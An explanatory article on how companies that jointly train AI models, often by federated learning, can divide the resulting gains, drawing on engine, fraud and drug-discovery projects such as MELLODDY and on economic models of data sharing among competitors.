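# Dividing the gains from AI models trained on several companies' data

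## Shared models trained on several companies' data

A shared model is an AI model that several companies train on their combined data. Companies build such models mostly because none of them alone has enough examples of what they want the model to recognise, such as a machine about to fail or a fraudulent payment. A good shared model saves its owners money or earns revenue from outsiders who pay to use it. The companies then have to decide how to divide these gains, and no standard method exists for that.

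### Why one company's data are often too few

Models that predict breakdowns have to learn from records of past breakdowns, and careful companies have few. Airlines replace or overhaul engines before they fail, so an airline may hold years of sensor readings but almost no records that run up to a failure. Landau, de Pater and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning framework for collaborative remaining useful life prognostics*, estimated how much this shortage worsens predictions. They gave each of six imaginary airlines the full simulated history of one engine, then predicted how many flights three other engines had left. Models that the airlines trained alone had a typical error of 15.8 flights on average. A model the airlines trained jointly, without moving any data, had an error of 9.9 flights, and a model trained on all six records in one place had an error of 6.3.

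One airline, D, did better alone. Its own model was off by only 8.6 flights because its engine happened to fail much like the test engines. Landau and colleagues argue that joining is still the better choice because no airline knows beforehand which failures it will face. That is fair, but with six training engines and three test engines, a different selection could easily have favoured another airline.

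In drug safety, the Ames test uses bacteria to show whether a substance causes mutations. A model that predicts its result is reliable only for molecules similar to those it was trained on, and each company has tested different kinds of molecules. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* (Rodríguez-Belenguer, Amberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which BASF, Merck Healthcare, Novartis and Sanofi each trained a model on confidential compounds. The models were then tested on 2,442 compounds from the published literature that no company had used in training. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the four models scored 0.27, 0.27, 0.36 and 0.47, and a majority vote among them scored 0.51. The company with the 0.47 model had trained on 6,894 compounds, against 1,010 to 1,232 for the others, and gained the least from the vote.

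Banks have a similar problem with fraud, since each sees only some of the types in circulation. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) simulated five banks, each with 200,000 artificial payments and a different mix of fraud types. It measured performance by the F1-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Models trained at single banks averaged 0.643, compared with 0.903 for the jointly trained model and 0.925 for a model trained on all the data in one place. Most of the gain came from fraud types missing from a bank's own records, on which banks using the joint model scored above 0.94. A real network may gain less, because fixed rules generated the simulated frauds and all five banks had equally large data sets and behaved honestly.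 Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran its own trials on 10 million artificial transactions. According to Broker News' *Swift and ANZ collaborate on AI fraud detection initiative*, the joint model was twice as effective at spotting known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data.

### Two ways of training together

The companies can copy all their data to one place and train a model there. This gave the most accurate model in both the engine and the fraud experiments, but companies seldom agree to it. Airlines, for instance, are reluctant to hand over even anonymised engine data.

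The alternative is federated learning, in which each company trains on its own data and sends back only model updates. Engineers first developed it for mobile phones; here the participants are a small number of organisations with large data sets. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), the EU's own data protection authority, describes a round in its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* roughly as follows:

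1. A coordinator sends every company the same starting model.
2. Each company trains its copy on its own data and its own computers. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.
3. Each company sends the coordinator its new parameters, or only the changes to them. The raw data stay where they are.
4. The coordinator combines what it has received into one model.
5. The coordinator sends the combined model back to all the companies, and the next round begins.

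Training runs for a fixed number of rounds or until the model performs well enough. In the fraud simulation, three to five rounds were nearly sufficient.

The usual way to carry out step 4 is federated averaging. If company *i* has *n_i* training examples out of *n* in total, and its training produced the value *w_i* for some parameter, the combined model gets

*w* = Σ (*n_i* / *n*) · *w_i*.

Suppose one company has 3,000 examples and arrives at a value of 2.0, while another has 1,000 and arrives at 4.0. Weighted by number of examples, the combined value is ¾ × 2.0 + ¼ × 4.0 = 2.5. Dividing the proceeds by the same weights would take into account only the amount of data. Airline D had the shortest record of the six airlines, with 63 flights against as many as 89 for the others, but its own model was the best.

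Some groups exchange parameters directly with one another, without a coordinator. The four chemical and drug companies used a simpler method. Each trained its own model, and Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona then combined the models' answers without further training.

Information can still leak when companies keep their raw data on their own systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns that an attacker who studies the updates may work out, for example, whether a particular record was in the training data. Companies can limit this risk with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record influences the model much. But the noise makes the model worse. In the simulated bank network, the score fell from 0.920 without noise to 0.879 under a loose privacy setting and 0.791 under a strict one, so the banks would have smaller gains to divide.

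### Contributors, orchestrators and customers

Contributors are the companies that supply data. An orchestrator coordinates them, trains or hosts the model, and handles access and payment; Pompeu Fabra did part of this work for the four companies. There may also be outside customers, who supply no data and pay to use the model. One company can have several of these roles. Amsen (2026), in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, reports that the drug maker Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models through its TuneLab platform and in return trains the models on their data. Lilly is thus both the orchestrator and the owner, and it compensates its partners with access to models.

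How much value these parties create together is a separate question from how much each one captures, or keeps. The business-school professors Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff, in *The Added-Value Theory of Business* (strategy+business), call creating value a cooperative process and capturing it a competitive one. They define a company's added value as the total created with the company present, minus the total the others would create without it. If competition is unrestricted, no company can expect to capture more than its added value. Brandenburger and Stuart, in *Value-Based Business Strategy*, derive the same limit from game theory, under certain conditions.

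Their example is the glass in a laptop screen. Laptops can't be made without glass, so glass as a whole is enormously valuable. But several manufacturers make it, and computer makers would hardly notice if one of them disappeared, so each manufacturer's added value is only pennies per machine. Similarly, an airline whose engine records closely resemble those of five other airlines may be contributing to something indispensable and still have little bargaining power.

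Contributors can also create a lot of value and receive little of it. Ten drug companies trained models together from 2019 to 2022 in a project named MELLODDY. Andrew Buchanan, then at AstraZeneca, one of the ten, told Amsen, "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out." Companies that contributed little data gained more from the project.

### Why a model is harder to divide than a harvest

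*Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) starts from the observation that data are non-rival, meaning that many can use them at once without using them up. When farms pool their wheat, each tonne that one farm takes leaves less for the others, but any number of firms can train on the same million labelled images. Models are non-rival too, so driving software trained on those images can run in one car or in a million. Three companies with a shared model can therefore each have a full copy, but they must still divide the money it earns and the right to decide who else may use it.

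Companies that train a shared model get little guidance from costs when dividing the gains. A steel supplier will not accept less than the steel cost, because it no longer has the steel after delivery. A company that contributes its records still has them, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts the cost of making one more copy of data at close to zero.

Non-rivalry also upsets a familiar way of paying for inputs, which is to give each unit what one more unit would add. In the simplest version of Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm's output is

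*Y* = *D*^η · *L*,

where *L* is labour, *D* is data and η, a number above zero, measures how much data matter. One more worker adds *D*^η, so paying all *L* workers on this principle costs *D*^η · *L*, which is the entire output. Paying for the data on the same principle costs a further η · *Y*. With η at 0.1, the bills come to 110 for every 100 that the firm produces. If output merely doubled whenever the firm doubled all its inputs, as economists usually assume for ordinary goods, the bills would come to exactly 100. Here a firm that doubles both its labour and its data more than doubles its output, and there is not enough to pay everyone at that rate.

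The income from a model can shrink as more people use it, even though use does not deplete the model. *Pricing the Unpriced Asset* (2026), on how to value company data under accounting standards, notes that a non-exclusive data licence may lose value with each further licence the owner grants. Similarly, Jones and Tonetti expect some firms to hoard their data for fear that selling it will help a newcomer displace them.

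### A proposal for industry

Fink, Netland and Feuerriegel (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Across Company Borders*, proposed a way for industrial companies to train models together. One of the two main hurdles they saw was that factory data can reveal machine settings, product composition, yields and downtime, which a customer could use in price negotiations and a competitor could use to catch up. They suggested federated learning to address this, but cautioned that its standard form has no formal guarantee of privacy.

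The other problem was that companies run their machines under different conditions. A model trained on one company's pumps may do badly at another company whose pumps run hotter or faster, which is called domain shift. Fink and colleagues proposed combining federated learning with domain adaptation, which trains a model to rely on patterns that look the same in every company's data. They added that federated learning is enough by itself where conditions hardly differ.

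Their article was a short viewpoint without experiments, and other researchers have since worked on the technical side. *FedIFL* (2025) covers companies whose motor-driven machines fail in different ways, and tests its method on real machines. *Heterogeneity-Aware Personalized Federated Learning for Industrial Predictive Analytics* (2026) fits a model to each participant. That complicates the economics, because companies that receive different models may gain very different amounts from the same cooperation.

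Fink and colleagues advised companies to begin in small, trusted partnerships, partly because fair "value-capture distribution models" did not yet exist and would require a better understanding of the micro-economics. They proposed no rule for dividing the value and no test of fairness. They also expected new businesses in AI-as-a-service, where a third party coordinates the cooperation and sells access to the model over a network without handing over the model itself. They thought small and medium-sized companies had the most to gain from other companies' data. They did not say how much the third party should keep or what it would owe the companies whose data it used.

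### Three pump makers

A small example makes the problem concrete. Companies A, B and C make pumps, and each has records of how its pumps ran and when they failed. They can train a model that predicts breakdowns and sell its use to outsiders such as waterworks. Revenue depends on whose data go into the model:

| Companies that train together | Yearly revenue (millions of euros) |
|---|---|
| A alone | 4 |
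| B alone | 2 |
| C alone | 0 |
| A and B | 9 |
| A and C | 6 |
| B and C | 3 |
| A, B and C | 12 |

Each row is a coalition, the game theory term for any group that might work together, including a single company. The value function is the rule that assigns each coalition its number. The first three numbers are the companies' standalone values, which are what each could earn from a model trained only on its own data.

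C's records are too thin to support a model that anyone would pay for, but A's revenue rises from 4 million to 6 million a year when C joins. A and B earn 6 million between them separately and 9 million together. All three would earn 6 million separately and 12 million together, so full cooperation creates another 6 million a year. The table does not show how A, B and C should divide the 12 million, and the rules economists have devised for such cases do not all give the same answer.

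## How much a shared model adds for each company

The pump example took its revenue figures as given. In practice somebody has to estimate them by tracing the effects of the extra data. More data lower the model's error. The lower error has value only if it changes a company's decision, such as when to overhaul an engine or which molecule to make, and the new decision cuts costs or brings in revenue.

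The value can get lost at any of these steps. In the engine experiment, joint training cut the typical error by about six flights. If an airline overhauls each engine before its predicted failure, with a safety margin equal to the typical error, the joint model could let it fly each engine about six flights longer. But if a regulator requires an overhaul after a fixed number of flights, the airline saves nothing by using the better model.

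### The learning curve

Tsoy and Konstantinov, in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, give the usual formula for the link between data and cost. Their example is a taxi company that uses a model to schedule its drivers. A better model can lower the company's costs, because drivers spend less time in traffic jams, or make the service worth more to passengers, because taxis arrive sooner. For the first case they write the expected cost of one unit of output as

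*c*(*n*) = *a* + *b* / *n*^β.

Here *n* is the number of data points, *a* is the cost with a perfect model and *a* + *b* is the cost without any machine learning. The exponent β, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how easy the task is to learn. The cost falls faster with more data when β is higher.

The formula has some theoretical support. If a company already knows the general form of its production process and needs data only to estimate the parameters, the avoidable part of the cost shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, so β is 1. For a model that sorts cases into classes, the extra cost is roughly proportional to the shortfall in accuracy, which shrinks more slowly on hard tasks.

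Suppose two companies service pumps. Upkeep costs 100 euros per pump per year with a perfect model and 500 euros with no model, so *a* is 100 and *b* is 400. Let β be ½. The small company has 100 breakdown records and 1,000 pumps, and the large one has 1,600 records and 16,000 pumps.

| | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep per pump, own records only | €140.00 | €110.00 |
| With 2,400 records added from elsewhere | €108.00 | €106.32 |
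| With the two companies' records combined | €109.70 | €109.70 |

The same 2,400 added records save the small company 32 euros per pump and the large company 3.68 euros, because the large company's own data already contained most of the information in such records. The large company still gains more in total, about 58,800 euros a year against 32,000, because it uses the model on sixteen times as many pumps. If the two combine only their own records, the small company saves about 30,300 euros a year and the large one about 4,800. A company's gain therefore depends on how much data it already has, how much data the others bring, and how widely it can use the model.

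The large company gains more from combining data when the task is harder. With β at ¼, combining the two sets of records would save it 95 cents per pump instead of 30. Tsoy and Konstantinov also find that companies have more reason to share data when the task is harder to learn.

Ten companies with equal amounts of data could together get roughly the predictive power of one company with ten times as much data as each of them, according to *Using Federated Machine Learning to Overcome the AI Scale Disadvantage* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. At β = ½, that would remove about two thirds of each company's avoidable cost.

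The calculation leaves out the cost of training and the effects of competition, although a competitor's lower costs may reduce a company's own profit. It also assumes that all the data come from the same distribution, so a record from one company is as informative to another as a record of its own.

### Different products and different tests

That assumption often fails, as it did for airline D, whose own engine model beat the joint one. Another company's records may improve the model less than the formula predicts from their number, or make it worse.

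Drug makers predict how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug, and whether the drug is toxic. These are called ADMET properties. Apheris' *Where ADMET models break, and why federation is the right fix* describes a 2025 study by Schliephacke, Kuhn and Friedrich of the German drug company Merck KGaA, who added public data from the biotechnology company Biogen to Merck's own. For one property, the rate at which cells pump a drug back out, the public data covered new kinds of molecules, and the number of overconfident predictions halved. For properties where the public molecules largely resembled Merck's, the extra data brought no benefit and occasionally made the model's confidence estimates less reliable.

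A separate problem is that two laboratories can measure the same property under different conditions and get numbers that do not match. Marti Head of the drug maker Amgen told Amsen that this affects data on biologic drugs, such as antibodies, and limits how well models work across companies. Apheris keeps incompatible versions of a test separate and considers poor harmonisation worse than none.

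Apheris runs federated-learning networks for drug makers, so it has a commercial interest in joint training. But its main conclusion makes joint training harder to sell to a company with a large archive of ordinary data. Apheris concludes that a contribution should be valued by what it adds to the other companies' coverage, not by its number of records.

### MELLODDY

The best-documented attempt to train AI models on competing companies' data is the MELLODDY project. Hugo Ceulemans, scientific director at Janssen Pharmaceutica, began proposing the idea to other drug companies around 2016. Ten companies joined, including AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK and Novartis. The EU paid part of the costs, and Owkin, an AI start-up, ran the training platform.

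The companies contributed results of assays, which are laboratory tests of what a molecule does, such as whether it blocks a certain protein. *MELLODDY* (2022), the consortium's paper, counts more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules in over 40,000 assays. Most of these came from quick screening tests and were used only as supporting material. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) puts the main measurements at about 100 million. The companies had still tested far less than 1% of the possible pairs of molecule and assay, and the model was meant to predict the missing results.

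Companies rarely run identical assays, and a list of a company's assays would tell competitors what it is working on. The engineers therefore split the model into a trunk and a head. The trunk turns a molecule's structure into a set of numbers useful for many predictions, and the head uses those numbers to predict the results of particular assays. All ten companies trained one shared trunk, while each trained its own head on its own assays and kept it private.

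After each training step, the companies sent encrypted updates to a server, which added them up without being able to read them. Every data point had the same weight, so companies with more data had more influence on the trunk. Partners also tried schemes that evened out the companies' influence, but the shared model did better when data points were weighted equally.

Each company chose which assays to include, prepared the data according to a jointly approved manual and dropped assays with too few results. CORDIS's *MachinE Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug DiscoverY*, the European Commission's record of the project, states that all ten companies put in most of their accumulated discovery data. All ten had to take part in every training step, because if one company joined or left alone, the others might work out which molecules were its own. Access to the trunk did not depend on how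 much a company had contributed. The encryption that protected the companies also made it harder to measure what each had added, which Oldenhof and colleagues considered a drawback if partners ever wanted to sell the model and share the proceeds.

To measure the gain, each company compared the joint model with one of the same design trained only on its own data. Both models predicted results for molecules held back from training. According to the blog post *Paper comment* (2023), by a chemist whom Ceulemans had once supervised, the consortium separated training and test molecules by chemical family. This is a stricter test than a random split, which leaves near-copies of the training molecules in the test set.

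The consortium expressed each gain from the joint model as a share of the gap between the company's own model and a perfect one. The baselines below are from *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, and the gains are from Oldenhof and colleagues.

| Task | Score (1 is perfect) | Company's own model | Typical share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting molecules into active and inactive | AUC-PR, which rewards finding the active ones without false alarms | 0.6 to 0.8 | 4% |
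| Estimating how strong an effect is | R², the share of the variation explained | 0.3 to 0.4 | 2% |

A company whose own model scored 0.70 at sorting would have reached about 0.71 with the joint model. *Paper comment* reports gains of up to 12.5% on the first task and 4.8% on the second.

The consortium also measured how often a model could give a confident answer about an unfamiliar molecule. Oldenhof and colleagues report a 10% increase, *Paper comment* a median of 5.5% and the 2026 review 12%. The three sources may have measured the increase differently, for instance in percentage points or as a share of the remaining gap. *Paper comment* calculates that a 5.5% increase would give a company usable predictions for 55,000 more molecules in a library of a million, but adds that most of the new confident predictions were that a molecule would do nothing. Those predictions save a company some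 wasted tests but don't identify new drug candidates.

Gains were markedly larger for assays on safety and on how the body handles a drug. According to Apheris' article, written by the person who led AstraZeneca's contribution to the project, this is because nearly all companies measure properties such as toxicity and absorption, whereas they test against different proteins because they pursue different diseases. Data from one company's safety and absorption tests therefore helped predict the results of another's. This fits with the Merck KGaA result if useful partners are those that measure the same property on different molecules.

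All ten companies improved on all the measures, but it is less clear whether the large contributors got a fair return. Andrew Buchanan complained that those who put in a lot got little out, as the learning curve would predict, and *MELLODDY* found that returns diminished as the total amount of data grew. *Gaps in AI-Driven Pharmacokinetic Property Prediction for Early Drug Development*, a 2026 review, says that even companies with large volumes of data benefited, which it sees as lessening the concern. These findings are compatible, since a large contributor may gain something but less than a small one. Outsiders have trouble matching a company's gain with its contribution because the platform anonymised the scores it displayed.

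### Protein structures and drug properties

A newer project had larger gains, though against a different baseline. It trained a model to predict the shape of a protein together with a drug molecule bound to it. Such models learn mostly from a public archive of more than 240,000 protein structures, but Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* counts only about 10,600 that contain an approved or experimental drug. Drug companies have many more in their own files. Five of them, AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda, used federated learning to continue training OpenFold3, an openly available model from a group at Columbia University, on their private structures.

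Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports that five companies trained a model on 20,167 private structures and tested it on 1,056 others. The share of test structures for which the model predicted the contact area between drug and protein well rose from 35.6% to 52.1%, and the share for which it placed the drug molecule correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%. On MELLODDY's scale, each gain closes about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score.

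MELLODDY compared its joint model with what each company could do alone, whereas these figures use a public model trained on few drugs as the baseline. The joint model's lead over the strongest public model was 10 or 11 percentage points. Apheris says the joint model also beat every model trained further on one company's data, but doesn't give the size of that lead in its summary. That lead is the relevant one for dividing the gains, because a company that leaves the group can still train the public model on its own data.

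The terms were more even than MELLODDY's. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* reports that each company supplied several thousand structures prepared to a common standard and had 16 of the 80 processors, which ran for nearly a month. The organisers synchronised the companies' training so that all would contribute equally. Only members that take part in a project receive its model, and they own it. This partly conflicts with Amsen's account from April 2026, in which the training was meant to improve the public version for everyone. The difference affects the model's value to the companies, because a model that competitors can download gives its makers no lead over them.

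Four companies, including AstraZeneca, have since begun a second project, AISB Bind, to predict how tightly a drug molecule binds to its target protein. The project's results are not yet available.

Apheris also runs a network for ADMET properties. Five drug companies train a model together on it, and two more are joining. The model covers more than 100 measured properties and, like MELLODDY's, has a common trunk and private heads. Apheris has proposed that each member of such a consortium bring at least 10,000 data points for the common properties. It has published arguments for why the network should help, but no measurement of how much the network has helped.

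The ExpansionRx challenge, a public contest, gives some indirect evidence. About 370 groups competed to predict drug properties whose measured values the organisers kept secret. According to Collaborative Drug Discovery's *Applying a Focused Modeling Strategy in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx Blind Challenge*, Inductive Bio won with a model that draws on confidential data from a consortium of partners. The company also used its own experiments, public data and a carefully built set of models, so its win does not show how much the partners' data helped.

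### From accuracy to money

All of these results are accuracy scores, as are the published gains in finance. The fraud trials by Roth and colleagues and by Swift used artificial payments, so they saved no bank any money. A bank would also need more information to convert the joint model's higher F1-score into euros.

Two banks can gain quite different amounts from the same model, and its F1-score alone is not enough to tell which bank gains more. Suppose 300 frauds of 1,000 euros each reach a bank. One model catches 180 of them and raises 20 false alarms. Another catches 270 and raises 180 false alarms. Both have an F1-score of 0.72. If a false alarm costs the bank 50 euros in staff time, the first model is worth 179,000 euros and the second 261,000. If a false alarm costs 1,000 euros because customers leave when the bank blocks their payments, the first is worth 160,000 euros and the second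 90,000.

In drug discovery, more steps separate a model's score from any financial gain. *Paper comment* asks why MELLODDY did not report enrichment, which is how many more active molecules a company finds by testing the model's top picks than by testing at random. Enrichment would at least have measured the laboratory work saved. But even large savings in that work come early in a long process. Aled Edwards, who heads the Structural Genomics Consortium, a research partnership, told Amsen that inventing a medicine takes 10 to 20 years from the discovery of its target and that AI may shorten the first year to six months.

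*Machine Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug Discovery*, a set of slides from the MELLODDY project, lists an assessment of the business case among the project's aims. It also reports a second-year gain of 1.63% on ADMET-type tasks, against a target of 1%. CORDIS's later report calls model performance the most realistic short-term proxy for efficiency and gives no figure for savings or profit. Computing, one part of the cost, came to 1.189 million dollars in the third year.

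Dividing a gain in money requires knowing how much the shared model is worth to each company, and how much a model from every other coalition the company might have joined would be worth to it. An accuracy score can replace these values only if a point of accuracy is worth the same to every company, which is unlikely among ten drug companies with different research programmes. Each company could estimate the value from the decisions it made differently because of the model, but it would be giving that estimate to the partners it was about to negotiate with.

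## When the contributors compete with each other

If the partners sell to the same customers, joint training improves each company's competitors' models as well as its own. A company can lose more business to a stronger competitor than it gains from its own improvement, so it may refuse to take part. In some cases the partners together earn less than before, so there is no gain to divide.

### Two taxi companies

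Tsoy and Konstantinov worked out when two competitors, such as two taxi companies, would both agree to pool their data. The price that company *i* can charge falls as either company sells more:

*p_i* = 1 − *q_i* − γ · *q_j*.

Here *q_i* is the company's own output, *q_j* is its competitor's, and 1 is the highest price any customer would pay. γ measures how similar the services are. When γ is 0, the competitor's sales don't affect the company's price, and when it is just below 1, customers hardly care whose taxi they take. When γ is negative, each company's sales help the other.

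In the basic version, known as Cournot competition, each company chooses how much to sell. In equilibrium, when neither can do better by changing its output alone, a company's profit is the square of

*q_i* = (2 − γ − 2*c_i* + γ*c_j*) / (4 − γ²),

where *c_i* and *c_j* are the two companies' costs per ride. Its profit rises when its own cost falls and drops when its competitor's cost falls. After pooling, both companies have the same data and the same cost. If costs follow the learning curve *a* + *b*/*n*^β, company *i* gains from pooling only if

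(2 − γ)(*n_i*^−β − (*n_1* + *n_2*)^−β) > γ(*n_j*^−β − *n_i*^−β).

The left bracket reflects what the company saves by having more data, and the right bracket reflects its present cost lead over the competitor, which it gives up. Rearranged, the condition requires twice the company's own saving per ride to exceed γ times its competitor's saving.

Suppose one company has 1,000 data points and the other has 500. For an easy task (β = 1), pooling their data saves the smaller company four times as much per ride as it saves the larger one, so the larger company gains only if γ is below 0.5. At β = ½, the smaller company saves about 3.3 times as much, and the larger one gains only if γ is below 0.61. The smaller company always gains, because it saves more than the larger one and γ is less than 1.

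Companies can also compete by setting prices (Bertrand competition), which is usually fiercer. The larger company's own saving then has a weight of 2 − γ² instead of 2, so the company refuses sooner.

| Highest γ at which the larger company gains | Easy task (β = 1) | Harder task (β = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies choose quantities | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Companies choose prices | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The larger company is also more willing to collaborate if its competitor brings more data. At γ = 0.8 and β = 1, with quantity competition, the smaller company would need about 630 data points instead of 500 for the larger one to agree. When γ is zero or negative, both companies gain from collaborating, whatever their sizes.

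A refusal can be wasteful. Let the highest price be 100 euros, the cost per ride 50 + 40/√*n* euros and γ 0.8, with output in thousands of rides. The model then gives these profits:

| | Larger company | Smaller company | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses its own data | €307,300 | €292,200 | €599,500 |
| They pool their data | €305,800 | €305,800 | €611,700 |

The larger company would lose about 1,500 euros by pooling, so it refuses, although the smaller one would gain about 13,700. Customers would probably benefit too. Tsoy and Konstantinov show that pooling raises the combined benefit to companies and customers if the companies' costs are already close. In this example, close means within about 13 euros, and the actual gap is 52 cents.

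A payment of 5,000 euros from the smaller company to the larger would leave both better off. But no payment can do this when the smaller company has almost dropped out of the market. For example, suppose the services are identical (γ = 1) and pooling would lower the companies' costs from 50 and 74 euros to 48 for both. Before pooling, the larger company earns 608,400 euros and the smaller one 400. Afterwards each earns 300,400, so together they are 8,000 euros worse off.

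### Sharing part of the data

Tsoy and Konstantinov also considered two companies that each choose what fraction of their data to share, assuming they reach a compromise by a standard rule, the Nash bargaining solution. In this model, the smaller company always shares all its data. The larger one does so only if the companies are close enough in size or their services differ enough.

Their formula is an approximation for cases where data affect only a small part of the cost. For the companies with 1,000 and 500 data points, it implies that at γ = 0.8 the larger company hands over 16% of its data if β is 1 and 26% if β is ½. In effect, the smaller company uses data to compensate its partner for cooperating. If the larger company had 10,000 data points, it would hand over about two of them if β is 1, or about eight if β is ½, and receive all 500 of the smaller company's.

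### Three or more competitors

With more competitors, a company also has to consider which of the others will cooperate without it. Tsoy and Konstantinov simulated markets of three to five companies with an average of about 1,000 data points each. The company with the most data proposes a group first, and the proposal fails if any invited company refuses. When that company has formed a group or run out of proposals, the company with the next most data takes its turn.

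With three companies of fairly similar size, the average group shrank from about three members to about 1.5 (two companies working together and one alone) as the services became more alike. Groups were smaller when the companies' amounts of data differed more. Task difficulty had little effect in this case, as moving β from 0.6 to 1 changed the average by about 0.001.

Tsoy and Konstantinov also analysed an open agreement that any company may join. If one company joins, every company with less data joins as well, so any companies that stay out are the ones with the most data.

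Like the learning curve, these results assume uniform data and no training costs. They also assume that the law allows pooling and that each company knows how much data its competitors have. The uniformity assumption may matter less than one would expect. In one extension, the companies' data have different averages, which makes pooling less useful, but the companies still agree to it under the same condition. The form of customer demand matters more. If customers spend a fixed share of their income on the two companies' identical services, the company with more data never gains from pooling.

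### Giving data to a much larger competitor

In the taxi model, the company with less data wants to share because sharing lowers its own costs. *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets*, a paper in *Management Science*, describes a small company that gains by giving away its data without getting any in return.

The small company is a specialist that sells in one market, such as smartwatches. Its competitor is a generalist that has a monopoly in another market, such as web search, and has just started selling watches too. Data from each market improve the generalist's product in the other. The strength of this effect, θ, is how much one unit of sales in one market adds to what customers will pay for the generalist's product in the other. The specialist first decides whether to share its data. Both companies then choose how much to invest in quality, and finally how much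 to sell.

If investments stayed fixed, the specialist would lose by sharing its data. The data would improve the generalist's search engine, which would attract more users and produce more data for improving the generalist's watches. But sharing also leads the generalist to invest less in watches, because every watch customer it takes from the specialist now reduces the data it receives for its search engine. The generalist therefore sells fewer watches, and the specialist expands.

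In the model with θ = 0.2, sharing for free raises the specialist's sales by about 6% and its profit by 12%. The generalist sells about 3% fewer watches, but its total profit rises by 3%. Watch buyers lose because the two companies together invest less and sell 0.5% fewer watches. Search users gain unless θ is above roughly 0.31, because the generalist then cuts output in its main market as well.

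The specialist still gains if the companies compete on price or if it faces two generalists, and it does best by sharing all its data. It may not gain in a mature market, where the generalist has little quality investment to cut. The economic model also covers only one round of competition. A generalist that later wants the whole watch market could use the data to drive the specialist out.

Because both companies gain from sharing, either could pay the other, and a weak specialist might pay the generalist to take its data. The generalist also gets better terms by entering the market. If it stayed out, the specialist would gain nothing from sharing and could ask for money.

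The paper's example is Mobvoi, a smartwatch maker whose customers must let Google access the data its watch collects. Mobvoi also gets to use Google's servers, so its decision to require this does not show that it was trying to soften competition.

### Better models and lower prices

Customers still see some difference between the taxi companies even when both use the same model. *Duopoly Business Competition in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Ke and Liu, 2023) studies two companies whose services differ only in accuracy and price, as might be true of automated disease screening. The companies train a shared model, and each then adjusts it to its own data, so their final models may differ in accuracy. A customer who values a perfect service at *V* gets a net benefit of *V* times the accuracy, minus the price, and buys from whichever company offers the larger benefit.

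Take a million customers whose *V* is spread evenly between 0 and 100 euros. The formulas of Huang and colleagues give these results for a joint project that improves both companies' models:

| | Accuracy | Price | Revenue (millions of euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger company, before | 0.90 | €18.00 | 10.8 |
| Weaker company, before | 0.60 | €6.00 | 1.8 |
| Stronger company, after | 0.95 | €1.32 | 0.9 |
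| Weaker company, after | 0.93 | €0.65 | 0.2 |

Customers get better services at much lower prices, but both companies are worse off. Their services are now almost the same, so the companies undercut each other until little revenue remains. If the models were equally accurate, revenue would be zero.

This is an extreme case, because real companies also differ in brand, location and existing customers. A bank with its own branches is probably closer to the taxi model, and a company that sells only predictions is closer to this one.

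Huang and colleagues compared the two competitors with two companies that train together but sell in separate markets. Competition always lowered total profit, but its effect on the shared model depended on the privacy risk of contributing data. When the risk was low, the competitors contributed more, to avoid losing customers, and the model improved. When the risk was high, they contributed less and the model got worse.

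### Sharing revenue

Huang and colleagues propose that competitors pool their revenue and divide it according to what each contributed to the model. A company that strengthens a competitor then receives part of the revenue from the competitor's extra sales, which compensates the company for the advantage it gave up.

They simulated four ways of dividing the pool: equally, in proportion to the data used, by marginal contribution to accuracy, and by Shapley value, which is a company's average marginal contribution. The experiments used standard collections of small images divided between two imaginary companies. The shared model's accuracy improved by up to 25.7% compared with competition without sharing, and total profit rose by more than 300% in one setting. Dividing by the amount of data tended to produce the best model, because it rewarded extra data most strongly. *Promoting Collaboration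 in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) also recommends revenue sharing to counter competition among the partners.

Companies that pool their revenue have little reason to compete on price. In the example above, they would earn most if the stronger company charged 47.50 euros and the weaker one sold nothing. Half the customers would buy, and the pool would hold 23.75 million euros instead of the 1.1 million it would hold under competition. Huang and colleagues note that this could break antitrust law, and their main results assume that the companies go on pricing as competitors. Under that assumption, revenue sharing cannot compensate the stronger company in the example, because even the whole pool of 1.1 million is less than the 10.8 million it earned before.

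### What a side payment has to cover

Companies can instead keep their own revenue and pay each other directly. Nguyen, Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, propose that company *i* receive from company *j*

*p_ij* = ξ · γ_ij · (ε_j − ε_i).

Here ε is the estimated error of the model each company trains on its own data, including any artificial data it generates. γ_ij measures how strongly companies i and j compete, from 0 to 1, and ξ is a compensation rate that is the same for every company. If two companies' errors are 0.20 and 0.30, γ_ij is 0.8 and ξ is 5 million euros, the company with the worse model pays the other 400,000 euros. Companies that do not compete pay each other nothing. The payments add up to zero, so the group needs no outside money.

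Nguyen and colleagues cap ξ at the lowest amount that any company earns per unit of difference in error. Above the cap, the lowest earner would pay its competitor more than it gained and would do better to leave. They compare this to Google News, which closed in Spain after a 2014 law required it to pay publishers more than the service brought in there. But because the rate is the same for every company, one that gains much more than the lowest earner pays its competitors for only part of its advantage. The formula also treats a low error as a sign of a large contribution, although a company with an excellent model may hold data that add little to the others'.

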